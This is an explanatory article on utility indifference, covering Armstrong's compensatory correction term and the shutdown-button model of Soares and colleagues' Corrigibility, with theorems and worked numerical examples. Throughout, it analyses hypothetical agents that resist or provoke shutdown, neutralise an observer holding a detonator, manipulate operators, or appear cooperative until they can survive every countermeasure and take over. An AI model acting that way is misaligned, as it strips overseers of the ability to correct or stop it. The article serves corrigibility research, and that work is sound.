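# Utility indifference through compensatory rewards: how the correction term is built

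## Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

Utility indifference is a technique from AI safety research for removing an agent's incentive to interfere with a chosen event, most often its own shutdown or a change to its goals. The designer changes what the agent values so that it expects the same utility whether or not the event happens, and so gains nothing by making the event more or less likely. The change is made with a correction term, also called compensation, which subtracts the utility the agent expects if the event happens and adds the utility it would have expected otherwise. Stuart Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, set out one such construction, and he and others published further versions over the next eight years.

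If an agent resists shutdown because it would lose something by shutting down, a fixed reward might make up for the loss. It isn't obvious why the correction term needs to be more elaborate than that.

### Agents that maximise expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to every possible course of the world, with higher numbers for courses the agent prefers. An agent is rarely sure which course will follow from an action, so it averages the numbers, weighting each by the probability it assigns to that course. This average is the action's expected utility, and the agents in this literature choose the action with the highest expected utility. An agent that acts repeatedly chooses a policy. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines a policy as a rule that gives the probabilities of the agent's actions after every history, where a history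 is the sequence of observations and actions so far.

An agent's choices depend only on how the expected utilities of its actions compare. Adding 50 to the utility of every possible world raises every action's expected utility by 50, so the agent chooses exactly as before. Suppose the 50 is added only to worlds in which it rains tomorrow. If the agent cannot influence the weather, every action still gains the same amount and its choices don't change. But if it can seed clouds, the bonus gives it a new reason to do so. Adding a constant to one branch of the future is therefore harmless only if the agent cannot affect which branch comes about.

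A capable agent can affect whether it is shut down, and most goals give it a reason to prevent shutdown. Take an agent whose utility is the number of letters it sorts correctly this year. If someone switches it off in March, it sorts fewer letters, so its utility is higher if it stays on. It doesn't have to fear death or have a special drive to survive. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) follow a 2008 argument by Stephen Omohundro in holding that this reasoning applies to almost any utility function. They hold that it also applies to changes of goal. Even if an agent learns that its programmers meant to give it a different utility function, it will judge the proposed change by the function it has now, and so will judge it to be bad.

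Soares and colleagues think it is better to remove the agent's incentive to keep the shutdown button unpressed than to penalise the agent for blocking the button or deceiving its operators. A penalised agent still stands to gain from an unpressed button, so it will look for ways to get one that fall outside the programmers' definition of blocking or deceiving. Even if it finds none, the programmers have built an agent that searches for ways around their penalty.

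### A payoff for shutting down

Soares and colleagues study the problem with a three-step model. The agent takes a first action, observes whether the programmers press the shutdown button, and then takes a second action, which can be to shut down. The task is to combine two utility functions. The normal utility U_N is the programmers' first attempt at stating their goals, and it may well be wrong. The shutdown utility U_S rewards shutting down. The model is deliberately simple, and the researchers were not proposing to add such a button to a real system.

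A satisfactory combination, on their account, should do at least five things:

1. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to cause a press, whether directly or by getting someone else to do it.
4. When the agent builds helpers or successors, it has reason to build only ones that also obey shutdown commands.
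5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

They knew of no utility function that met all five.

The simplest candidate has the agent maximise U_N if the shutdown button is not pressed. If it is pressed, the agent gets a fixed reward c for shutting down and a smaller reward for anything else. (Soares and colleagues write c_high for c.) The agent therefore shuts down on command, since doing so earns the larger reward. Under U_S alone, the level of c is arbitrary, because rewards of 10 for shutdown and 0 for anything else describe the same preferences as rewards of 1,010 and 1,000. But in the combined function, the agent can receive c only if the button is pressed, so the level of c determines whether the agent prefers a press to no press.

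Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to the agent, that it receives a fixed reward c if the button is pressed, and that the programmers press the button with probability 0.5 if the agent doesn't interfere. The agent can interfere to lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. Interfering reduces the value of continuing from 10 to 9 but doesn't change c. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × c, resisting a press is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × c, and provoking one is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × c.

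| Continuing is worth | Payoff c | Leave the button alone | Resist a press | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | **8.1** | 0.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | 10.1 | **18.9** |
| 10 | 10 | **10** | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 10 | 55 | **90.1** | 18.9 |

With no payoff the agent pays to keep the button unpressed. With a payoff of 20 it pays to get the button pressed.

These are instances of two theorems in *Corrigibility*. Theorem 1 applies when the agent has some action that lowers the probability of a press but also reduces U_N. The agent prefers that action to leaving things alone whenever c is below some threshold. Theorem 2 gives the same result for an action that raises the probability of a press, when c is above some threshold.

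The proof is a subtraction. Let v be the worth of continuing, k the cost of interfering, q the probability that no press comes if the agent does nothing about it, and d the amount by which resisting raises that probability. Resisting beats leaving the button alone by

d × (v − k − c) − q × k.

The first part is the gain from moving probability d from a payoff of c to a payoff of v − k. The second part is the loss from spending k in cases where no press was coming anyway. The total is positive whenever c is less than v − k − qk/d, and c can always be set low enough to meet this condition. In the example, the threshold is 10 − 1 − 0.5/0.4, or 7.75. The same steps show that the agent gains from provoking a press when c is greater than v − k + qk/d, or 10.25. Any c strictly between 7.75 and 10.25 makes the agent leave the button alone.

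The width of this safe range depends on how much utility the agent loses by interfering. If that loss falls from 1 to 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. As the loss approaches zero, both thresholds converge on 10, the value of continuing. Soares and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, and an agent that is good at manipulating people would presumably lose little by doing so.

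Setting the reward too high is also risky, because it gives the agent an incentive to be shut down. If the agent cannot reach its own button, it has to persuade the programmers to press it. The surest way may be to do something alarming, since the button is there to stop an agent that misbehaves.

Some actions that fit the theorems' description are harmless. For example, an agent might take extra care to make a helper program safe to shut down, which might reassure the programmers and make them less likely to press the shutdown button. The theorems establish only that when a manipulative action of this form is available, a badly chosen c makes the agent take it.

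These results don't depend on anything specific to shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, an informal companion to the 2015 paper, derives them from casino bets. A gambler with an even chance of winning 100 dollars, and 10 dollars otherwise, expects 55 dollars. If offered a 75 per cent chance of a prize reduced to 90 dollars, with the 10 unchanged, the gambler expects 70 and should accept the smaller prize for the better odds. If a coin instead decides between a red box and a blue box, each holding 100 dollars, the gambler expects 100. Raising the chance of red to 75 per cent gains nothing when both boxes pay the same, so doing it in return for taking 10 dollars out of the blue box lowers the expectation to 97.50.

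For this simple model, Soares and colleagues therefore set c equal to the most that U_N can yield if no press comes. In the example that is 10, so leaving the button alone beats provoking a press, but only by 10 to 9.9. The margin is thin because provoking reduces the agent's utility only when no press follows, which is rare. If the agent could make the press certain, the two options would tie. A correction that depends on the agent's action removes this weakness.

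### The right payoff moves

The bigger problem is that 10 is the right payoff only while continuing is worth 10. In the last row of the table, c stays at 10 but continuing becomes worth 100, so resisting yields 90.1 and leaving the button alone yields 55. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that starts out balanced between operation and shutdown and then wins the lottery. It can achieve far more with the money, as measured by U_N, so it has a new reason to keep people away from the button. Bad luck has the opposite effect. If the worth of continuing falls to 2 while c stays at 10, leaving the button alone yields 6 and provoking a press yields 9.1, so the agent tries to get itself shut down.

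A fixed reward can also fail when the agent's circumstances stay the same and it only learns something new. A participant in the discussion under *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, the forum post in which Armstrong presented the idea in 2010, gave an example. An agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a backup copy of it exists. Survival is worth 2 to it either way. Destruction is worth 2 if there is a backup and 0 if there isn't, so 1 on average. The designer adds 1 to the value of every world in which the agent is destroyed, which makes the average value of destruction equal to that of survival. Then the agent learns that it has no backup. Destruction is now worth 1 to it and survival is still worth 2, so it is no longer indifferent.

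So the compensation has to follow the agent's own expectations, which a person can't easily supply by hand. In Armstrong's original scenario, someone is ready to blow up an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI that prefers successful defection to destruction would first neutralize the explosives or the person. Setting the utility of destruction equal to the utility of defection would remove that motive, but the designer would have to know the utility of defection. Armstrong remarks that anyone who knew it would simply set it to zero or minus infinity. The technique is therefore of interest only when the utility function is too complicated for people to follow. Armstrong's 2015 post *Utility vs Probability* returns to this problem. The constant that balances the two branches depends on the probabilities the agent assigns to various worlds, so nobody can choose it without access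 to those probabilities.

### Changing values instead of beliefs

There is a more direct-looking way to get an agent to ignore its off switch, which is to make it certain that nobody will ever press the button. A reader proposed this under the 2010 post. Give every world with a press a prior probability of zero, scale up the remaining worlds so that their probabilities again sum to one, and leave the utility function alone. Armstrong agreed that the effect on behaviour would be the same, and Armstrong and O'Rourke later gave the name "effective disbelief" to acting as if an event could not happen while holding correct beliefs about it. (His looser phrasing can mislead here. In a note at the head of *AI caught by a module that counterfactually doesn't exist*, he explains that when he writes of an AI "believing" something false he means utility indifference, with the beliefs left intact.)

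Armstrong preferred changing an agent's values to changing its prior because of what could happen later. An agent able to improve itself might deduce that people had interfered with its prior, and why, and conclude that the interference was making it less effective. It would also have a motive to undo the change, because it would still prefer that the button not be pressed. If the button were pressed anyway, the agent would have to update on an event it had considered impossible, and the ordinary rule for updating probabilities would then involve dividing by zero. Armstrong had the same worry about a question-answering system. To make such a system ignore the consequences of its answers, a designer might send them through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them. A system that was certain its answers would be erased would almost always discover that they had got through.

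Armstrong wrote in 2015 that false beliefs are dangerous because they may not be stable. A commenter asked him to name one case in which giving an AI false beliefs and changing its utility lead to different behaviour, arguing that if there is none, one method can't be safe and the other dangerous. Armstrong admitted that his real reason was that all the proposals he had heard for giving an AI false beliefs seemed to fail, so changing utility "felt safer". He then suggested that altering one probability means altering many others to keep them consistent, whereas a change of utility is consistent automatically, but he allowed that changing a prior might be equivalent and said he would think more about it. The commenter replied that multiplying the probability of every world in which the event occurs by the same factor is also consistent, because this is what happens when an agent observes evidence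 for the event.

The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. The bookkeeping argument fails, and in a model where the agent can't influence the event or rewrite itself, the choice between the two methods is a matter of taste. The remaining worry is that an agent could examine its own workings and find a belief that its evidence contradicts. That's plausible, but nobody in these discussions proved it.

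A different reply to *Utility vs Probability* gives a firmer but more modest reason. Under mild conditions, a change of utility can reproduce the effect of a change of belief, but the reverse doesn't hold in general. If two utility functions favor different actions in the same possible world, no change to the probabilities of the worlds will make an agent with one behave like an agent with the other. A working off switch requires the agent to act differently after the switch is pressed, and a belief that it will never be pressed doesn't determine what the agent should do then.

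## Equalising utility across a chance event

The right payoff for shutdown changes with the agent's prospects, so a designer who fixes one number in advance will nearly always choose the wrong one. Armstrong's 2010 construction instead computes a separate correction for every history that could lead up to the event. It builds all of these corrections into the utility function at the start, so nobody has to adjust it later. The construction requires the event to be a matter of chance, such as a quantum measurement, rather than a person's decision.

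### What the correction should achieve

In 2010 Armstrong assigned probabilities to his scenario with the explosives. An AI that tries to take over can do so openly, or it can also neutralise the observer who holds the detonator. He gave the open attempt a 1 per cent chance of failing for some reason other than the explosives. He gave the attempt that includes neutralising the observer a 2 per cent chance, because a longer plan can go wrong in more ways. Pressing the detonator triggers a quantum device, which sets off the explosives with probability p.

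Suppose that success is worth 100 to the AI, that failure and destruction are worth nothing, and that p is 0.99. The open attempt succeeds only if the explosives don't go off and nothing else goes wrong, so it is worth 0.99 × 0.01 × 100, or 0.99. The longer plan, which includes neutralising the observer, is worth 98. If the value of destruction is raised to 100, the same as success, the open attempt is worth 99 and the longer plan is still worth 98. The AI then no longer has a reason to neutralise the observer, and the explosives almost certainly destroy it.

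The change doesn't make the AI cooperative. If cooperating is worth 60 to the AI, it still tries to take over, and the only difference is that the explosives work.

One number is enough here because every successful takeover is worth the same. In a realistic case, "in control" and "destroyed" each cover a huge range of outcomes, some of which the AI values far more than others. It isn't obvious which outcome in one range should equal which outcome in the other. Armstrong equates the averages instead, and the main task is choosing what to average over.

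### Sorting worlds by their history

Let X be a chance event that happens with probability p. In the 2010 report, X is a measurement with outcomes 1 and 0, and the corrected utility u* is written v. Two possible worlds in which someone makes the measurement belong to the same class E if they have the same history up to X. Each class divides into E1, the worlds in which X happens, and E0, the worlds in which it doesn't.

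For any set of worlds S, write U(S) for the average of u over S, with each world weighted by its probability. This is the utility the agent would expect if it were certain of ending up somewhere in S. The corrected utility u* follows this rule:

- in a world where nobody makes the measurement, u* = u;
- in a world in E0, u* = u;
- in a world in E1, u* = u − U(E1) + U(E0).

The proof that the two parts of a class become equal takes three lines. The correction is the same number in every world of E1, so averaging leaves it as it is:

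average of u* over E1
= U(E1) − U(E1) + U(E0)
= U(E0).

The utility function is unchanged in E0, so the average of u* there is also U(E0). The average over the whole class is p × U(E0) + (1 − p) × U(E0), which equals U(E0) for any p. Armstrong calls a utility function indifferent between two sets of worlds when their average utilities are equal, because moving probability from one set to the other then leaves the overall average unchanged.

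In two example histories, A and B, the event X has probability 0.9. In A, the average utility is 2 in worlds with X and 10 in worlds without it. In B, the averages are 5 and 12.

| History | Average with X | Average without X | Correction | Uncorrected, p = 0.9 | Uncorrected, p = 0.1 | Corrected, any p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | +8 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 12 | +7 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 12 |

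An uncorrected agent in history A would give up to 6.4 units of utility to reduce the probability of X from 0.9 to 0.1, while the corrected agent would give up nothing. The table also shows why the two histories need different constants. If the designer added 8 in both histories, the worlds with X in history B would average 13 and those without X would average 12, so an agent in B would want X to happen.

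The correction makes the agent indifferent to the measurement's outcome but leaves its other preferences unchanged. The agent still prefers history B to history A by 2 and will work to bring B about. It also cares whether the measurement takes place, because worlds without a measurement keep their original utility. If a third history has no measurement and is worth 11, the agent ranks it between A and B.

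Equal averages at the outset wouldn't be worth much if the agent could upset them by learning something. Armstrong's main theorem rules this out for everything the agent learns before X. Evidence works by eliminating worlds. But two worlds with the same history up to X produce exactly the same evidence up to X, so any observation that eliminates one of them eliminates the other as well. A class therefore survives whole or disappears whole. Within a surviving class the probabilities keep their proportions and the two averages stay equal, so the agent makes the same decisions before X whatever the value of p. (The printed theorem has "different values of X" at this point, but the proof concerns p.)

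### Why the event has to be random

Armstrong recommends that X be something like a quantum measurement, partly because the probability of such an event stays fixed. A coin that someone has already tossed and covered with a cup also has a 50 per cent chance of being heads, but only because the agent hasn't seen it. If the agent looks under the cup, the probability will change to 0 or 100 per cent.

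The other reason is that the correction can require dividing by zero. To compute U(E0), the agent sums probability times utility over the worlds in E0 and divides by the total probability of E0. If it discovers before X that X is certain, both the sum and the total probability are zero. The correction is then undefined, and what the program does depends on how its code handles zero divided by zero.

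The covered coin fails on both counts because the way it landed is already part of the history. Worlds with heads and worlds with tails therefore belong to different classes, so each class contains only an E1 or only an E0, and there is no average on the other side to correct towards. For every class to contain both, the past must leave the event open. Armstrong allows a coin toss in a chaotic environment as a second best, presumably because no agent could predict it in practice even if physics fixes the result.

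The chance that X fails to happen can be tiny, as long as it isn't zero. In the example with the explosives, the designer wants p as close to 1 as possible. The correction doesn't shrink as p approaches 1, because it depends on the averages within E1 and E0, not on the probabilities of those sets. When p is 0.999999, history A still gets +8. The agent's behaviour before X then depends on its estimate of what would follow in worlds to which it gives a one-in-a-million chance.

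### Merging histories and splitting them again

Nobody could list every possible history of the world up to some moment. Armstrong concedes that people are unlikely to manage to sort these histories into classes, and that the AI would be much better at it, though giving it the job is potentially dangerous. Lemma 3.1 in Armstrong's report makes the scheme more feasible by showing that classes can be combined without upsetting the balance.

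Let S be a union of classes, with S1 the worlds in S where X happens and S0 those where it doesn't. The lemma is that u* has the same average over S1 as over S0. The proof relies on X having the same probability p in every class. Then the part of each class with X is p/(1 − p) times as probable as the part without it, so S1 is p/(1 − p) times as probable as S0. The average over S1 weights each class by the probability of its X part divided by the probability of S1. Both probabilities are p/(1 − p) times their counterparts without X, so the factor cancels and each class has the same weight in the average over S0. Within each class, u* has the same average with X as without it, so its averages over S1 and S0 are equal.

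The lemma is correct, but its printed proof contains two minor errors. It gives the ratio of the probability of S0 to that of S1 as (p − 1)/p, which is negative; it should be (1 − p)/p. A few lines later, it uses (1 − p)/p instead of p/(1 − p), but this does not affect the result because the error appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

Suppose the agent can't yet tell whether it is in history A or history B and thinks them equally likely. Across the two, worlds with X average 3.5 and worlds without it average 11, so a single merged correction of +7.5 raises the X average to 11. The exact corrections, +8 in A and +7 in B, give the same average, so the merged correction works as well as they do while the agent remains uncertain.

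Once the agent learns whether it is in A or B, the merged correction no longer makes it indifferent to X. In A, the corrected utility is 9.5 with X and 10 without, so the agent would rather X didn't happen. In B, it is 12.5 with X and 12 without, so the agent would rather X did happen. The correction has to be refined to +8 in A or +7 in B as soon as the agent can tell the two histories apart. Armstrong's lemma guarantees that this refinement doesn't falsify any earlier calculation about the two together.

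The forum example with the backup copy is a case of a correction that nobody refined. The middle column shows the effect of adding the same 1 to every world in which the agent is destroyed, when a backup and no backup are equally likely:

| | Original | Corrected together | Corrected by class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed, no backup | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Destroyed, backup | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Survives, no backup | 2 | 2 | 2 |
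| Survives, backup | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Under the faulty correction, an agent goes back to preferring survival if it learns it has no backup, but prefers destruction by 3 to 2 if it learns it has one, which is at least as alarming. The correction also gives the agent a reason to check whether it has a backup. If it can arrange or prevent its own destruction, it can check first and then take the better option in each case, which raises its expected utility from 2 to 2.5. With the separate corrections in the last column, it gains nothing by checking.

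Armstrong made this mistake himself when he first thought of using one average for all the worlds with X and another for all the worlds without it. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing that extra information could make the two unequal. *Utility vs Probability* gives an example in which X is the result of a coin flip, and someone the AI dislikes is going to bet on it. Before the bet, heads and tails may look equally good to the AI, but once the person has bet on heads, the AI prefers tails. The classes are needed so that the AI values X and its absence equally given anything that could happen before X.

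A reader in the 2010 discussion thought this construction was unnecessary and suggested letting the value of being switched off track the value of staying on as news came in. Armstrong replied that if the utility function changed with every piece of news, anyone who controlled the news could trade back and forth with the agent and leave it worse off each time. The agent might also avoid information if ignorance served its current goals. The reader answered that the function needn't change, because it could always require being stopped to be worth as much as not being stopped, and only the resulting number would change.

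Armstrong accepted the description and added that the equality had to be defined in terms of histories, because new information would otherwise break it. Under the 2010 rule, every world belongs to one class and has one corrected value from the beginning. When the agent refines its estimate from +7.5 to +8, it is calculating that value more exactly, and its goals don't change.

The lemma also gives people a partial check. Using a cruder version of the AI's utility function that a human can follow, they can pick any set of histories and test whether the average utility is the same with and without X. The test requires p to be the same in every history. If X had probability 0.9 in history A and 0.5 in history B, the worlds with X would come mostly from A and average about 10.7, while those without X would come mostly from B and average about 11.7. The averages would differ even though the correction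 was perfect in both histories.

### The world's history or the agent's

Armstrong's forum version and the report define "the same history" differently. The forum version grouped worlds that the AI could not tell apart by any observation before X, though Armstrong added that ideally they should be indistinguishable in theory as well as in practice. The report groups worlds whose histories are actually the same. A case raised in the 2010 discussion shows that the difference matters.

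A reader proposed a plan for an agent that has become indifferent to being killed. The agent builds a helper that buys a lottery ticket, then shuts off its own senses until the plan has run its course. If the ticket loses, the helper tries to kill the agent. If the ticket wins, the helper pays out the prize. Losing is worth −1 and has probability 0.99, and winning is worth 99 and has probability 0.01, so the ticket by itself has an expected value of exactly 0.

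Grouping the worlds by what the agent has observed puts them all in one class, because it has observed nothing. The worlds in which nobody tries to kill the agent are the ones in which the ticket won, and their average utility is 99. The correction raises the worlds in which somebody does try to 99 as well, so the agent values a worthless ticket as highly as a certain prize.

Grouping by actual history removes the profit. The draw takes place before the attempt, so a lost ticket is part of the history, and every world in that class contains one whether or not the agent dies. The correction raises the utility of the worlds where the agent dies only to −1. Worlds with a winning ticket contain no attempt and keep their utility of 99. The plan is worth 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × 99, which is 0 again.

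Armstrong's reply also relied on the chance event. The agent in his design is indifferent only to the outcome of a particular quantum measurement. A helper can only activate the detonator that leads to the measurement, and by then the ticket has already lost. The reader accepted this answer. The lottery plan breaks the condition behind the merging lemma, since it makes death nearly certain after a losing draw and impossible after a winning one. A similar trick with a coin toss does cause problems for later constructions, in which the event is the button press itself.

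### Twin worlds and sets of worlds

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, gave two more ways of producing indifference to a chance event. The paper is about agents that learn their values from people, and this part of it prepares the ground for a method of changing an agent's goals. (It writes U for u and U′ for u*.)

One method pairs individual worlds. It describes each world by the values of a possibly infinite list of underlying physical variables, one of which records whether X happened. Each world with X then has a twin without X that has the same values for all the other variables. The designer gives each world with X the utility of its twin and leaves the utilities of the worlds without X unchanged. Armstrong thought it obvious that this achieves indifference.

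This works only if the list contains causes, such as other chance events and the agent's own actions, and leaves their consequences to follow. If the list also included the fact that the machine lost power, a world in which the shutdown signal arrived and the power went off would have as its twin a world in which no signal arrived and the power went off anyway. That twin is worth just as little, so the reset would change nothing. X must also be independent of the other items on the list, so that the worlds with X have the same relative weights as their twins without it. Even then the pairing is awkward. In 2010 Armstrong considered matching worlds one by one but gave up on it because worlds keep diverging after X. He couldn't see how to match a particular world in which the AI had exploded with a particular one in which it had come to dominate.

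His other 2015 method uses averages again, and he suggests that it may be easier in practice. It divides the worlds into sets so that every world is in the same set as its twin, and no evidence the agent could meet before X changes the relative probabilities of the worlds within a set. It then applies the 2010 formula to each set, subtracting the set's average with X from worlds with X and adding its average without X. The proof is the same as before. Since the relative probabilities within each set can't change before X, the equality can't either.

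The classes defined in 2010 meet this condition because worlds with the same history yield the same evidence. But the sets can also be larger. Histories A and B can share a set if X is equally likely in both and the agent won't learn before X which one it is in. The four worlds of the backup example can't share a set if the agent can check for a backup, because checking changes the no-backup worlds' share of the set's probability from half to all or none. If the agent's knowledge of its own actions counts as evidence, a set also can't include worlds in which the agent acted differently before X. Armstrong relies on this when he argues that no decision before X can change the proportions inside a set.

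The condition is stronger than the proof requires. It fixes every world's share of the whole set, which also fixes the probability of X within the set. The proof uses only the proportions among the worlds with X and, separately, among the worlds without X. An agent that could change the probability of X without changing those proportions would still gain nothing by doing so.

The two methods differ in what the agent does after X, if it is still running. Suppose a letter-sorting machine receives a shutdown signal one minute before it loses power. It can start a new batch, which the power cut will leave in disorder, or return the loose letters to their trays. If the signal had been blocked, starting the batch would have been better.

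| | Start a batch | Return the letters |
|---|---|---|
| Original utility, signal blocked | **12** | 8 |
| Original utility, signal gets through | 1 | **3** |
| Signal gets through, corrected by sets | 10 | **12** |
| Signal gets through, reset to twin | **12** | 8 |

The machine would return the letters if the signal got through and start the batch if it didn't, so the averages are 3 and 12 and the correction by sets is +9. Because this correction is the same for both actions, the machine ranks them as u does and returns the letters. The reset replaces each action's value with what the action would have achieved had the signal been blocked, so the machine starts a batch it knows it can't finish. Before the signal arrives, the two machines are equally indifferent, since both expect 12 whether or not it gets through. The reset may be adequate for a device that explodes at once, but correcting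 by sets is clearly better for any agent that has to keep acting sensibly after X.

The averages must reflect what the agent will actually do. If the designer treated the two actions as equally likely, the averages would be 2 and 10 and the correction would be only +8. An agent that foresaw its own choices would then expect 11 with the signal and 12 without it, so it would have an incentive to block the signal. The designer can predict the agent's actions in the worlds with X from u alone, before knowing the correction, because the corrected and original utilities rank those actions identically.

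Both methods raise or lower the utility of worlds with X to match that of worlds without it. The corrected values of 10 and 12 for histories A and B are therefore what those histories would be worth if X never happened. Correcting in the opposite direction would also make the agent indifferent, but the values would be 2 and 5, and Armstrong notes that the agent would then behave as if the shutdown always worked.

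Under the direction Armstrong chose, the agent has no reason to prepare for X. A forum reader objected that this makes shutdown untidy, because the AI might start flying aircraft or running a nuclear plant even when it knew that people were about to blow it up. Armstrong replied that this was still better than letting the AI take over.

### The signal and the button

A person pressing an off switch isn't a quantum measurement, so Armstrong puts the chance event inside the wiring. The button sends a shutdown signal along a wire, where a random process either lets the signal through (X) or blocks it. The designer makes blocking extremely unlikely, so the button works in practice. Armstrong remarks that the designer could make blocking impossible, but that this might interfere with the AI's reasoning about what would happen otherwise.

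The gate makes the event easy to specify, because the correction only has to refer to whether a pulse gets past a particular point in a wire. "Someone presses the button" would be much harder to specify, since it is unclear whether it includes leaning on the button, pressing it by remote control or pressing a copy of it. The adjustment requires little understanding of what u rewards, although something still has to calculate the averages.

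The correction makes the agent indifferent to whether the gate blocks the signal, but not to whether someone presses the button. A press that works becomes worth as much as a press that fails, which can still be less than no press. Suppose undisturbed operation is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 0. If someone presses the button and the gate blocks the signal, engineers stop to examine the machine, which reduces the value of that day to 9. The correction therefore raises the value of a successful shutdown from 0 to 9. The agent still loses 1 whenever anyone presses the button, so it will give up as much as 1 unit of utility to prevent a press.

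The gap would be larger if the engineers responded to a failed button by pulling out the plug, because the world with the blocked signal would then be worth hardly more than shutdown. The correction would add almost nothing, and the agent would try to prevent a press almost as hard as it would without the correction. If the engineers instead responded to a failed press by giving the agent a faster processor, it would want people to press the button. Armstrong states that the AI has no motive to cause a press and is "purely indifferent". The agent is indifferent to the signal, but it is indifferent to the press only when a press whose signal fails makes no other difference to anything it values. The formula doesn't ensure this, though a designer could try to arrange it, for instance by sending every means of shutdown through the same gate and having a blocked gate stay blocked.

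Indifference also doesn't make the agent look after the equipment. Armstrong points out that the agent might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials, and he concludes that the designer has to combine indifference with more active measures. He still considers it very valuable that the agent has no motive to attack the point where it is most vulnerable.

The reader who had suggested altering the AI's prior instead of its utility doubted that even this would help much with the explosives. The AI would ignore the possibility that the explosives will go off, but it would still avoid alarming the observer, who might call the power plant or press some other button that the AI doesn't know about. So it would appear entirely cooperative until it had enough power to survive every human countermeasure.

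The numbers in Armstrong's example support the reader's point. An open attempt was worth 99 to the corrected AI, and a plan that also neutralised the observer was worth 98. Suppose that an open attempt alerts other people, who stop it with probability r by some means outside the correction, and that neutralising the observer prevents the alarm. The open attempt is then worth 99 × (1 − r), which falls below 98 once r exceeds roughly 1 per cent, so almost any second line of defence restores the motive to neutralise the observer.

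Armstrong granted that the difference might be small, but thought there could still be one, because the AI might neutralise all the other countermeasures first and so give people time. He also admitted that the explosives weren't an ideal example, and suggested that a better one was the question-answering system whose answers have a tiny chance of being erased before anyone reads them. The reader had no objection to that and thought the idea potentially useful.

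## A correction that depends on the agent's action

Armstrong's random gate in the wire makes an agent indifferent to whether a shutdown signal gets through, but not to whether anyone sends one. Soares and colleagues apply the correction to the button press instead. If that works, the agent has no reason to prevent or provoke a press, and the wiring needs no random process. But the agent can influence a button press, unlike a quantum measurement, so the size of the correction has to depend on what the agent does.

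### The formula

In the three-step model, the agent takes an action a1, receives an observation o, and then takes a second action a2. The observation includes whether someone has pressed the button. For each a1, the agent assigns a probability to every observation that might follow. After seeing o, it picks the a2 with the highest utility. It picks the a1 with the highest expected utility, given the a2 it would choose after each observation.

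The combined utility U is

U(a1, o, a2) = U_N(a1, o, a2) if o contains no press,

U(a1, o, a2) = U_S(a1, o, a2) + f(a1) if o contains a press,

and the correction term is

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

Here E[U_N | no press; a1] is the average of U_N over the observations without a press, weighted by their probabilities after a1, assuming the agent then takes its best second action. The other average is calculated the same way for U_S over the observations with a press. As in Armstrong's 2010 rule, the correction subtracts the average on the side where the event happens and adds the average on the other side. Unlike in that rule, each side has its own utility function, and there is one correction for each first action instead of one for each history.

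Soares and colleagues call the added part a bonus and the subtracted part a penalty. The bonus compensates the agent for what it would have achieved without a press, which removes its incentive to prevent one. The penalty takes away what the agent expects from U_S after a press, which removes its incentive to cause one.

Suppose that after some first action the agent expects 10 from U_N if no press comes and 3 from U_S if one does. The bonus is 10 and the penalty is 3, so f is 7 and a press is worth 3 + 7 = 10. With only the bonus, a press would be worth 13 and the agent would prefer a press. With only the penalty, a press would be worth 0 and the agent would try to prevent it.

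Now add a second option, B, which gives 8 without a press and 6 with one, so that f is 2:

| First action | U_N without a press | U_S with a press | f | Uncorrected, 10% chance of a press | Uncorrected, 90% chance | Corrected, any chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 7 | **9.3** | 3.7 | **10** |
| B | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 | **6.2** | 8 |

An agent without the correction chooses A if it thinks the chance of a press is below 40 per cent, and B if it thinks the chance is higher. It would do better still by choosing A and keeping people away from the button. The corrected agent chooses A and has nothing to gain from changing the chance of a press.

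A single correction for both actions wouldn't do this. If f were 7 for B as well, B would be worth 8 without a press and 13 with one. An agent that could raise the chance of a press above 40 per cent would then do so and choose B.

The action-dependent correction also widens the thin margin that a fixed payoff left. If provoking a press cuts the value of continuing from 10 to 9, the payoff now falls to 9 as well. Provoking a press is then worth 9 at every probability below 1, so the agent loses the full unit.

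### Why the definition isn't circular

Calculating f requires knowing what the agent will do after a press, because that determines how much U_S it gets. But the agent's choice after a press depends on U, which contains f.

The problem goes away because f(a1) doesn't depend on the second action. By the time the agent chooses a2, it has already taken a1, so f(a1) is a constant. If a clean shutdown scores 3 under U_S and carrying on scores 0, then adding 7 to both gives 10 and 7, and the shutdown still scores higher. After a press, the agent therefore chooses the second action that maximises U_S alone, which we can work out without knowing f. The second actions determine the two averages, the averages determine f, and f determines the value of each first action.

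Theorem 3 of *Corrigibility* applies the same observation to show that an agent that observes a press chooses its second action exactly as an agent with utility U_S would, so it shuts down.

It matters that the penalty is an expectation. If the designer instead subtracted the U_S the agent actually obtained, a clean shutdown would be worth 3 − 3 + 10 and carrying on would be worth 0 − 0 + 10. Both equal 10, so the agent would have no reason to shut down.

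The formula does need a condition that the paper leaves unstated. If a first action makes a press certain, there are no observations without a press to average over, so the bonus is undefined. (An action that makes a press impossible leaves the penalty undefined, but then the correction never applies.)

### What the agent maximises before a press

Write v_N(a1) for E[U_N | no press; a1], the amount of U_N the agent expects after a1 if no press comes. Theorem 4 is that the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher v_N. Without a press, U is the same as U_N, so its average is v_N(a1). With a press, its average is

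E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)
= E[U_S | press; a1] + v_N(a1) − E[U_S | press; a1]
= v_N(a1).

If q is the probability of a press after a1, the expected utility of a1 is (1 − q) × v_N(a1) + q × v_N(a1), which is v_N(a1). The probability q has dropped out. It follows that the agent won't sacrifice any v_N, however little, to make a press more or less likely. (Nor will it sacrifice any to keep its shutdown machinery working, as Soares and colleagues show in Theorem 6.)

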